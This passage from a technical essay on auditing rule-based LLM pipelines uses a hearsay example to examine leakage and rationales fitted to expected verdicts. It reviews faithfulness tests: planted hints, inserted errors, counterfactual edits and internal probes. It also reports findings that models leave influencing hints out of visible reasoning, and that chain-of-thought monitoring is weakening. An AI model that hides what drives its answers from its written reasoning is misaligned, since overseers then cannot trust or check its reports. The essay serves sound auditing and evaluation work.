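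Chen and colleagues then supplied the state themselves. The right state raised accuracy by 7.3 points for Llama and 11.9 for GPT-OSS, and a wrong state gave results about 15 points worse than the right one. Each state corresponds to exactly one action, so telling the model that a note is "superseded" is close to telling it to choose "update". The experiment therefore shows that models respond to a strong hint, but not that a state the model names for itself leads to its decision.

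The equivalent mistake in the hearsay pipeline would be to add the question "Is this the kind of second-hand testimony that courts exclude?" Changing the answer would probably change a model's verdict, but only because the question restates the verdict. A useful test is to edit an answer that does not determine the verdict on its own, such as "made out of court", and check that the verdict changes only when it should, given the other answers.

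Code can compute the action from the state, so the decision always follows the state. When Chen and colleagues did this with the same definitions, accuracy was 45.0% for Llama and 56.9% for GPT-OSS, about the same as before. The decisions were still limited by the accuracy of the states the models named.

The small average gains also hid larger shifts in opposite directions. With the state field, Llama was right 17.5 points more often when it should have used a note and 14.2 points less often when it should have asked the user. Llama never got all four cases in a family right with either prompt, and GPT-OSS did so in 1.7% of attempts without the field and 5.0% with it.

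### Changing a rule

A rule change can affect every case. If code applies the rule, the operator can list every verdict that changes by running the old and new versions on the stored answers. Someone still has to decide which of those changes are right.

This only works if the new rule uses answers that the traces already contain. Suppose the operator adds the exclusion for a statement that a party's opponent offers against him. The old traces do not record who offered the evidence, so the model must answer a new question. It must do so only for cases with an old "hearsay" verdict, because adding a condition to the simplified rule can turn "hearsay" into "not hearsay" but never the reverse.

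The operator should put the new question about the opposing party in its own call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a model's judgement on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the same prompt. Adding the new question to an existing prompt may therefore change the answers to the old questions, and replaying the stored answers will not reveal those changes.

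Adding conditions can also make a rule too strict. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested checklists for judging reports. A set of six checks written by hand passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, depending on the model applying it, while a set of generated checks passed at most 4.2%. In another test, each added check caught more bad summaries but also rejected a few good ones. Twelve independent checks that each pass 95% of good reports would together pass only 54%.

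A good test set for a rule change contains both cases whose verdicts should change and cases whose verdicts should not. *Case as Judge* (2026) provides one for content moderation. Expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts from the social network RedNotes under a policy and under a revised version with detailed exceptions. The revision changes the labels of 10,000 posts (20%). A system that applied the old policy perfectly and ignored the revision would still score 80% on the new labels, but it would get all 10,000 of those posts wrong. The other 40,000 can be used to check whether an edit also changes verdicts that should stay the same. RuleChef's acceptance test, which rejects a patch if the held-out scores get worse, is less informative because a new error can cancel out a repair in the score.

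### Rewording a definition

Rewording is the hardest edit to control, because no code determines how the model will respond to the new words. For example, Sadowski and Chudziak's cue "testified in court" can mislead a model about testimony from a different trial, so the operator might change it to "testified in the current trial". The operator wants the answers for transcripts from other trials to change from "no" to "yes" and every other answer to stay the same.

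Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a procedure for revising definitions. The operator first runs the old definitions on a development set and finds the classes with the most errors. A person then reads five to ten of the affected texts and decides whether the fault lies with the model, the wording, the reference label or a question the policy never settled. Wording is revised only if it causes the same problem in most of these texts. The operator records the old and new wording and the expected effect, then tests both versions on separate cases with the same model, prompt and settings, and compares the results class by class.

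Tai and Li tried this on definitions for political violence and for politicians' claims of credit, and the revisions reduced the targeted errors on new texts. Some revisions helped both models they tested, while others helped only one, so an operator who changes the model should test old revisions again. Tai and Li also show that a written definition may omit what its authors know. When classifying claims of credit, trained coders had reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but independent coders who had only the published definitions reached about 0.43.

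Some answers will change between runs even without an edit, so the tester needs to run the old wording twice to measure that variation. It also helps to count repaired and newly broken answers separately. For example, the enhanced prompt in the study by Simpson and colleagues repaired a few wrongful rejections but caused 20 wrongful acceptances. Pairs such as the bystander's remark made for two different purposes are good test cases, because a model that relies on surface cues will tend to get one of them wrong.

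A reworded definition can also have no effect. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of categories in three sets of political texts, so that "rally" might carry the definition of "march". Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for only 10.8%, 12.9% and 3.2% of texts. It followed the original meanings for 55.8%, 20.9% and 30.3%, and most of its other answers matched neither. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) increased the models' reliance on the original meanings in all six combinations of model and dataset. It made the models more accurate on ordinary tests but, on the whole, no more likely to follow a new definition.

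Few operators would redefine "rally" as "march", but laws often give ordinary words unusual meanings. One remedy is to use meaningless category names. Lin (2026) tested this in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, giving four kinds of workplace message invented names such as "tomil" and "varek". GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 classified every message correctly from the definitions alone, at least with reasoning off. The test had only 48 messages, but it shows that newer models can follow a definition when the category's name has no conflicting meaning. Any solved examples in the prompt also need new labels, because Mishra and colleagues found that models followed the swapped definitions much more often when the examples agreed with them.

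An edit can also miss a second copy of the definition, because many pipelines describe each permitted answer both in the prompt and in the schema, which specifies the output format. Lin put correct definitions in the prompt and swapped ones in the schema. Accuracy fell from 100% to 73% for GPT-5.5 and from 52.5% to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, well below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was unaffected. Updating only one copy could therefore have a large effect, a small one or none, depending on the model. Keeping the definition in one place avoids the problem.

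A rewording that makes answers more uniform may not make them more correct. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a scoring guide on which five model judges disagreed most and, as a control, the same number of other parts. On one of three datasets, which contained news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, while rewriting the others made little difference. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably improve on any of the datasets. An operator who accepted the new wording because the judges agreed more would have had no evidence that their scores were better.

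## Intermediate answers that are shaped by the expected verdict

A pipeline can apply its rule correctly and still produce a misleading rationale if the model first reaches a verdict on the whole case and then answers the narrow questions to fit it.

Martin's nod, for example, is not hearsay under the full Rule 801 when his opponent in the case offers it against him. A model that has learned this from legal texts may lean towards "not hearsay", but none of the three questions covers who is offering the evidence. That verdict requires at least one "no", and the answer to the purpose question is the easiest to distort. If the model answers "no" there, the trace will falsely record that nobody offered the nod to prove that Martin punched James, even though the verdict is legally right and the code has worked properly.

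Under the simplified rule, the right answer to the purpose question differs from the right verdict only for statements made at the current trial, because a statement that asserts nothing also gets a "no" on purpose. A model that answers from an overall impression will therefore usually get the purpose question right, and its traces will look just like those of a model that worked out the answer.

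### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers first studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, most of which classify images. One neural network, g, looks at an image x and predicts a value for each of several named concepts, such as "black wings". Another network, f, predicts the label, such as the species of bird, from those values alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A person can correct a concept and see the label change, much as an auditor corrects an intermediate answer. The important difference from a rule pipeline is that f learns from examples. If it trains on the values that g produces, it can exploit anything they happen to contain. A fixed hearsay rule cannot do this, so in a rule pipeline the distortion has to come from the model calls. (The weighted combiner that Yang and colleagues built is closer to a concept bottleneck model, since it too learns from examples.)

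### What counts as leakage

Leakage means that a predicted concept carries information that its stated meaning does not contain. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines task leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If cᵢ is the true value of concept i and y is the correct label, the concept leaks when

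I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

In other words, the predicted concept tells more about the label than the true concept does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn this into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing by H(y), the total uncertainty about the label:

task leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)

Suppose a test set has 100 cases, of which 50 are hearsay. The right answer to "made out of court" is "yes" in 90 cases and "no" in 10, and none of those 10 is hearsay. One model wrongly answers "no" in ten other cases that are not hearsay. Another model gets a random tenth of each group wrong.

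| Answers to "made out of court" | Accuracy | Information about the verdict | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100% | 0.11 bits | 0 |
| Ten errors that fit the verdict | 90% | 0.24 bits | 0.13 |
| Ten errors at random | 90% | 0.03 bits | 0 |

The score distinguishes the two models even though both are 90% accurate, because random errors reduce the information that the answers carry about the verdict and errors fitted to the verdict increase it. It works less well for the purpose question, where the correct answers already contain almost all the information about the verdict, so leakage can add little.

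Information can also leak between concepts, when the predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do. Parisini and colleagues measure this as

max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

A hearsay model would show it if a "no" on purpose tended to bring a "no" on "made out of court" with it.

Their medical example shows why this matters to an auditor. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. In training, the model may learn to encode its estimate of the spread in the value for aggressiveness. A clinician who corrects that value then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

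### Why yes-or-no answers help but do not settle it

Many concept bottleneck models pass probabilities to the final classifier, f. Values of 0.6 and 0.9 both mean "yes", but f can treat them differently, so the exact value can carry hidden information. A plain "yes" or "no" can't carry information this way.

Researchers disagree about whether using yes-or-no concepts removes leakage altogether. Parisini and colleagues treat models with such concepts as free of leakage by definition, provided that developers train g and f separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) says that a weaker form remains, citing *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). Mahinpei and colleagues drew random, meaningless boundaries through a set of images of digits and tried to tell odd digits from even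 ones by which side of each boundary an image fell on. Accuracy was 55.8% with one boundary and 78.3% with a hundred, compared with 50% for guessing. With a hundred boundaries and predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, accuracy was 92.4%.

That experiment used the true yes-or-no values, so nothing leaked by the formal definition. But it shows that a long list of yes-or-no answers can contain a lot of information about a label, whatever the questions mean.

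The condition about separate training is the more serious problem for a rule pipeline. It keeps g from seeing the labels, but a language model used as g has probably already read the hearsay rule and many solved cases. A yes-or-no verdict also contains at most one bit of information, so a single yes-or-no intermediate answer can encode all of it.

### Tests for leakage

The simplest test is to predict the label from concepts that should be useless. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to recognise fours and fives, then used its two outputs to tell odd digits from even ones in a set with no fours or fives. Accuracy should have been 50% but was 69%. The outputs also reflected how much each image resembled a four or a five, which was enough to separate many of the other digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found the same on synthetic data, where useless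 concepts gave high accuracy as probabilities but only about 50% as yes-or-no values.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) extend this to concepts that are only weakly correlated with the label. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated, then predict the label from the weakest one, the weakest two, and so on. They average the amount by which predicted concepts outperform true ones across these steps.

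Another sign of leakage is accuracy above what the true concepts allow. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and set the label to "yes" if at least two were positive. The model's concepts covered the signs of only two of the numbers. When those two signs agree, they determine the label, and when they differ, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The true concepts therefore allow at most 75% accuracy, though Mahinpei and colleagues mistakenly put the limit at about 83%. A model whose two parts were trained together exceeded 90%, so its two concepts must also have carried information about the third number.

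Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images so that they no longer matched the images' content. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance, which was 1% on a set of photographs with 100 classes. A model with yes-or-no concepts fell to chance, but one with continuous concept scores still classified 65.3% of the photographs correctly, about as many as with the proper labels.

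Correcting a model's concept predictions can reveal leakage that its accuracy doesn't show. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple 3D shapes that both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced the predicted probabilities with the true concept values, one model stayed just as accurate, but the other fell 67 points below the accuracy that the true concepts allow. It had relied on information in the exact probabilities, which was lost when they were rounded to 0 or 1. A good result on this test doesn't rule out leakage.

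The shuffling test requires retraining, so an operator who calls a commercial model can't use it. The operator can easily check the accuracy limit, though, by running the executor on the right answers and comparing its verdicts with the pipeline's usual ones. If the model's own answers produce more correct verdicts than the right answers do, they carry information that the rule leaves out, as with Martin's nod.

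### Useful leakage and harmful corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having, because lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete list cannot be accurate. He calls leakage benign if the representation keeps the information that the concepts miss and stores everything about each concept in the part that a correction changes. He gave one bird classifier 22 named concepts and 500 extra unnamed values, and trained it to predict well when all the named concepts were set to their true values. It identified 73.3% of species, compared with 47.6% for a model limited to the 22 concepts, and responded better to corrections. For a typical species, about four of the five most heavily weighted inputs were the same in both models.

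He also argues that a leaky model still partly explains its predictions, and that no model can do more with an incomplete list of concepts. The second claim seems wrong for an audit. The restricted model makes more mistakes, but its predictions follow from the concepts it displays, which is what an auditor needs to confirm. The leaky model's extra 26 points come from values nobody can read.

His approach also needs a separate place for the extra information. The hearsay pipeline has none, so anything the questions miss can affect the verdict only through a false answer to one of them. Its designers could add a question such as "Does anything else in the case affect whether the rule applies?" and send every "yes" to a person.

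Espinosa Zarlenga later co-wrote a paper that qualifies his argument. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both of his conditions and still perform much worse when someone corrects a concept. This happens because f learns to combine particular mistakes in the concepts with the unnamed values, so correcting a concept while leaving those values alone can produce a combination that f handles badly.

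They tested this on bird photographs with sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding an objective that penalises each harmful step reduced this to 51.4% and the average harm at the worst point by 93%. The harm was small even without this addition, so the finding is mainly a warning for reviewers, who rarely have time to correct every concept.

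In a rule pipeline, correcting a false answer can make a correct verdict wrong. If a lawyer changes the purpose answer for Martin's nod from "no" to "yes", every answer in the trace is then true, but the verdict becomes "hearsay", which is wrong under the full rule. When this happens, the pipeline's rule probably leaves out a condition.

### Evidence from text

All these measurements come from image models or synthetic data, and they may not carry over to a language model that answers questions from a prompt. In a related comparison on text, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve language models judge 2,205 pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, either all in one call or each in its own call. Separating the criteria lowered the average F1 score against human judgements by 0.2 points when the models gave only verdicts,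 and by 3.0 points when they also wrote rationales. Separate calls might have scored higher if joint calls had biased the specific judgements towards an overall impression.

This is weak evidence against leakage. The same person judged all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, so the human answers may reflect an overall impression that joint calls happen to match. The researchers also chose their prompts by how well they worked in joint calls. No rule combined the five judgements into a verdict, so the models had no verdict to fit their judgements to.

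In psychology, a halo effect occurs when a general impression influences specific ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this effect in language models that score essays, with an average correlation of 0.26 on its measure. When models and people used the same scoring scales, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has models judge one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid such effects. A halo effect resembles leakage between concepts, but it doesn't show that a model fits its answers to a rule's outcome.

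### A separate-call test

A more direct test, offered here as a proposal, would put the same questions to the same model in four ways:

| Version | Sees the other questions | Sees the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | no | no |
| With the rule | no | yes |
| With the questions | yes | no |
| Joint | yes | yes |

Each separate call starts afresh, with the case, one question and its definition, and no mention of hearsay. In another call the model gives its verdict outright, v. For the hearsay rule, "yes" favours "hearsay" and "no" favours "not hearsay". Let n₊ be the number of cases in which an answer goes against v in the separate call but favours it in the joint call, and n₋ the number that change the other way. Over n cases, the pull towards the verdict is

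pull = (n₊ − n₋) / n

If 12 answers out of 100 change, 10 towards v and 2 away from it, the pull is 8 points. If the direction of each change were random, at least 10 of the 12 would go towards v only about 2% of the time. The tester should also run each version twice, as when testing a reworded definition.

The cases need known answers, because a change towards v can be an improvement. For example, recognising that a gesture asserts nothing helps to answer the purpose question. The most informative cases are ones where a right answer, taken alone, suggests the wrong verdict, such as Martin's nod when his opponent offers it, or testimony at the current trial that a party offers for its truth. Another version could state a proposed verdict in the prompt and check whether the answers change to match it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether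 an earlier judge's score shifts the next one.

A small measured effect would not show that the model's answers are independent of the expected verdict. The model may recognise a hearsay problem without being told the rule, especially if the question uses the rule's phrase "the truth of the matter asserted". Plainer wording, such as "Does the remark have to be true to be useful to the party?", makes this less likely.

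Leaving part of the case out of the prompt is more reliable than hiding the rule. The code already splits each case into the issue and the evidence, and the model needs only the evidence to answer where someone made a statement and whether it asserts anything. If the prompts omit the issue, those for the bystander's remark are identical whether a party wants to prove the colour of the light or that the bystander was conscious, so the answers cannot depend on the expected verdict. The purpose question cannot be protected this way because it requires both the statement and the issue, which together are usually enough to predict the verdict.

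## Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answers

Suppose the hearsay pipeline asks the purpose question about the conscious bystander, and the model answers "no" with this reason: "The remark shows that the bystander could speak, whether or not the light was red." The reason is legally sound, but a reader can't tell from the trace whether the model relied on it or only on the mention of consciousness.

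An explanation can be correct even if it played no part in producing the answer. Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, trained models to imitate a formula that assigns each list of eight numbers to one of two classes. Each model learned both to name the class and to write out the calculation, but in separate replies, so neither reply could draw on the other. One model, Phi-4, reached the right class every time in its written calculations but only 47% of the time in its direct answers, which is no better than guessing. When the two matched, a reader who saw them together would naturally have assumed that the answer came from the calculation.

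Researchers therefore test whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer by changing something and checking how the answer responds, or by examining the model's internal computation as it runs. The table shows four such tests applied to the hearsay example.

| Test | What the tester does | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | adds "a judge thinks the answer is yes" to the prompt | the reason left out something that changed the answer | whether reasons also mention influences that nobody planted |
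| Inserted error | puts a false step into the reason and lets the model continue | the answer did not depend on that step as written | whether the original step had any effect |
| Counterfactual input | changes the fact on which the reason relies | the answer does not depend on that fact in the way stated | whether the model reacted to something else that changed with it |
| Internal measurement | records the model's internal activity as it answers | the answer draws heavily on something other than the reason | what the activity means |

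### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

The tester asks the model a set of questions without hints, then asks them again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the hint changes F answers and the reasoning mentions it in M of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is M/F. The rate excludes cases in which the hint doesn't change the answer, since there is no influence to report.

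Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models mentioned hints based on an earlier answer least often, in 35.5% of cases. Young compares these results with the 25% rate that Anthropic researchers found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

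Where the mention appears also matters. Reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. In the companion study *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Both texts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the thinking text did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best acknowledgment rate in the first study, mentioned the hint only in its thinking text in 92.5% of cases. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it. A pipeline that keeps the short reason and discards the thinking text would therefore lose most of the evidence used in this test.

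The 55.4% is probably somewhat too high, because the search terms included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up for other reasons in a thinking text of several thousand tokens. Some of the models might have picked the same wrong answer without the hint, and then there was nothing to acknowledge. The choice of method matters a great deal. Hints that appealed to a professor's authority were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9%, when language models judged the full reasoning, but the most openly acknowledged when Young searched for keywords.

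The hint test works well for exposing bad explanations. If adding a judge's opinion changes the purpose answer from "no" to "yes", and the stated reason covers only the bystander, the reason is incomplete. A high acknowledgment rate is weaker evidence that a model's explanations are complete, because they may include some influences and omit others. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The association between consciousness and "not hearsay" is more like a helpful hint, because it usually leads to the right answer.

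### Errors inserted into the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

Jia and Mu's experiments, in which models continued from a planted error, show how much of this variation comes from difficulty. Gemma 2 9B followed such errors far more often on hard reasoning problems than on school mathematics, but the mathematics problems had wrong numbers and the others had wrong sentences. Jia and Mu therefore also put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, where the model followed them in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times as often as in school mathematics. It followed wrong sentences in school mathematics in only 6.5% of cases. Among general-knowledge subjects, which all had the same format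 and kinds of error, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

The paper's statistical model attributes 98.8% of the variation it explains to the task and 0.8% to the type of error. This seems too strong, because wrong sentences misled the language model in at most about a quarter of cases on the harder arithmetic, so the type of error made a large difference there. Difficulty still had a clear effect.

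On school mathematics, the model usually reached the right answer without commenting on the error. Jia and Mu put these silent recoveries at 94.5% and open corrections at 1.6%. A silent recovery would leave a trace with a false step, a right answer and no mention of the conflict between them. The exact split is unreliable, though, because the share of recoveries counted as silent across all the tasks ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions Jia and Mu gave the model that classified them.

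An auditor cannot be certain from a planted error whether the model relied on its original reason. Suppose the tester changes the reason to "The remark is useful only if the light was red". If the model still answers "no", it may have been ignoring its reason all along, or it may have detected that the planted sentence is false. If it answers "yes" instead, the test shows only that such a sentence can influence the answer. The original "no" may still have been effectively determined before the model generated the original sentence.

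### Which steps made a difference

A gentler version of the test leaves the reasoning alone and measures how each step changes the likely answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and had it finish 50 times from that point. For a step a that follows the text s, they calculated

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the share of continuations from just before the step that reach the model's original answer, and Q(s, a) is the same share for continuations from just after the step. The researchers counted a step as consequential if they could be at least 95% sure that it had changed this share by more than 10 percentage points.

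In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in two sentences that look equally important. The first had no effect, but the second, about the position of one point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, at 1.8% of all steps for the smallest model with its reasoning mode off. Language models that read the solutions were poor at finding these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A model trained for this task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on solutions with right ones. The tests used mathematics problems and small models, so the figures may not carry over to legal reasoning, but they are a strong reason to doubt that an auditor can tell which sentence in a written rationale decided the answer.

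Du and colleagues also combined this measurement with a planted hint on 100 moral dilemmas. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most responses with the hint, then, no step made a measurable difference to the answer, including any that mentioned the hint. A model can therefore pass the hint test even when its reasoning has no measurable effect on its answer.

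A step can have no measured effect on the model's answer and still be part of a sound argument for it. If a model would get a small sum right anyway, writing the sum down doesn't change the answer, even though the answer requires it. Measuring a step's effect shows whether the step influenced the answer, but not whether it helps justify the answer.

A tester can measure how much the written reason contributes to the model's answer on one hearsay question with only 100 answers, 50 requested before the model has written any reason and 50 after. If the model answers "no" 49 times before and 50 times after, the written reason contributed almost nothing.

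### Models that need less written reasoning

If models rely least on their written steps when a question is easy for them, better models should rely on those steps less often. Du and colleagues saw signs of this in one model family, where the share of responses likely to be right from the first step rose from 25% to 39% as model size grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

Tests of current models support the same conclusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model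 can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

OpenAI's research suggests that this will continue. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what their written reasoning contains.

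A model that can answer without written reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes. But few questions in a rule pipeline would take a competent person 40 minutes. Splitting a decision into narrow questions makes each answer easier to check, but it probably also makes the written reason for each answer less likely to have influenced it.

### Changing the factor said to be decisive

A counterfactual test checks whether the answer changes in the way the stated reason implies. For example, if the reason for "no" is that the remark would be useful even if it were false, the answer should change when the case is edited so that the remark's usefulness depends on its truth, and should stay the same when only other details change.

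Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that developers should train models for consistency across related inputs, give a general form for such requirements:

φ = 1[R(x₁, x₂) → S(y₁, y₂)] − 1

Here x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's outputs for them. R is a relation between the inputs, such as "the same case except for the purpose", and S is the relation the outputs should have when R holds, such as "opposite answers". The arrow means "implies", so φ is 0 if the model meets the requirement and −1 if it does not.

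The choice of the second input largely determines what the test can show. To tell whether the model relies on the stated factor or the suspected one, the tester has to vary the two independently. The obvious change, having the party offer the bystander's remark to prove that the light was red, alters both. It makes "yes" the right answer, but it also removes the word "conscious" from the text, so a model that relies on that word would change its answer too and pass.

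| Case | Truth of the remark matters | Text mentions consciousness | Right answer | Answer from the association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The light was red", to prove the bystander was conscious | no | yes | no | no |
| "The light was red", to prove the bystander spoke English | no | no | no | yes |
| "The patient was unconscious", to prove the patient was unconscious | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "The light was red", to prove the light was red | yes | no | yes | yes |

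Only the cases about English and about the patient distinguish a model that applies the stated reason from one that relies on the association. A model that gets all four cases right is not relying on the association alone, but it could be using another cue that happens to fit. It could also be combining the stated reason with the association, which might then determine the answer only in less clear cases.

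The test requires no access to the model's internals and works on commercial models, which makes it the most practical of the four for a pipeline operator. Its weakness is that someone has to think of the rival explanation first. Editing the cases also takes legal skill, because they must be realistic and have no other relevant differences.

### Measurements inside the model

With an open-weight model, a tester can examine the model's calculations directly. Jia, Benton and Easley set conditions for faithful reasoning that concern the path from prompt through reasoning to answer, and they describe two ways to measure that path.

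One test is masking, in which the software blocks access to the prompt while the model produces its answer, so the answer can draw only on the reasoning. The software then compares the resulting probabilities with those produced without masking. A large difference suggests that the answer normally draws directly on the prompt. Blocking access to the reasoning instead should show how much the answer depends on it.

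The other uses gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change at each token would affect the answer. If gₜ is the size of this effect for token t, the share due to the reasoning is

(sum of gₜ over the reasoning) / (sum of gₜ over prompt, reasoning and answer)

Jia and colleagues checked these measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen's reasoning as more faithful. The gradient measures ranked the models in this order, but masking the reasoning gave the opposite ranking, with a clear statistical difference. This is only modest evidence for the gradient measures, since even a random ranking of two models would be right half the time.

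Another approach is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Jia and Mu built probes that predicted whether Gemma would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. Their accuracy seemed to be 99.9% when keywords determined the correct labels, but fell to 75.0% when a language model assigned the labels more carefully. The higher figure came largely from a flaw in the keyword labels.

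A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. When Jia and Mu pushed Gemma's internal activity along the direction a probe had identified, the model's behaviour did not change. An intervention along eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

All these measurements concern where an answer comes from, and none expresses the model's calculation as a reason. For example, a gradient might show that the word "conscious" strongly affected the answer about purpose. That would be a useful warning, but a model that reasoned properly would also depend on the word, because it names what the party wants to prove.

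### Rules recovered from a trained classifier

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to write down a classifier's decision process as a short rule. The researchers applied the method to small language models they had trained to output only a label, for tasks such as spotting spam, toxic comments and sarcasm.

The method has four steps:

1. While the classifier reads a text, software converts its internal state at each word into scores for the words in its vocabulary, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. For the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "amazing" appears at "soooo", although the text does not contain it.
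2. The software looks for words that appear much more often when the classifier gives one label than when it gives the other. It keeps the best few, up to 16 in the main tests, and excludes words that name the task or its labels.
3. It fits a rule to the classifier's own decisions. In the main version, each word has a weight, and the label depends on whether the weights of the words present, plus a constant, add up to more than zero.
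4. It tests how often the rule and the classifier agree on new texts.

In the example, "amazing" counts toward a positive label, but "bad" and "worse" outweigh it, so the rule gives a negative label, as the classifier did.

Across six two-class tasks, a one-word rule agreed with the classifier on 76.7% of texts, and a 16-word rule agreed on 88.8%. Agreement with 16 words was 98.3% for spam but 75.0% for sarcasm. Rules built from 16 words that occurred in the texts averaged 71.7%, so the internal readings contain information that the wording of the texts does not.

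Two systems that are both usually right will usually agree, however differently they work, so 88.8% agreement doesn't mean the rules reproduce 88.8% of the classifier's logic. Given the accuracy of the classifiers and the rules on each task, they would agree on about 81% of texts even if their mistakes were unrelated. Gao and colleagues also refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's decisions, keeping the same words. The refitted rules agreed with the classifiers about as often, at 88.7%.

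The classifiers' mistakes are more informative than their correct decisions, which a rule can match just by being right. On 281 texts that a classifier got wrong, the rule made the same mistake 66.2% of the time, and the refitted version did so 63.7% of the time. The rule therefore failed to reproduce about a third of the errors, which are the decisions an auditor most needs to explain.

In a further experiment, agreement with the classifier rose as the explanation got worse. A small separate model learned to predict from the text which of the 16 words would appear inside the classifier, and the same fixed rule then used its predictions. When the model was trained only on the words, agreement was 91.1%. Extra training on the classifier's verdicts raised agreement to 93.3%, but the F1 score for predicting the words fell from 0.686 to 0.655. On sarcasm, the F1 score fell to 0.363 while agreement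 reached 89.3%. The predicted words had come to carry information about the verdict, much like the leakage in concept bottleneck models.

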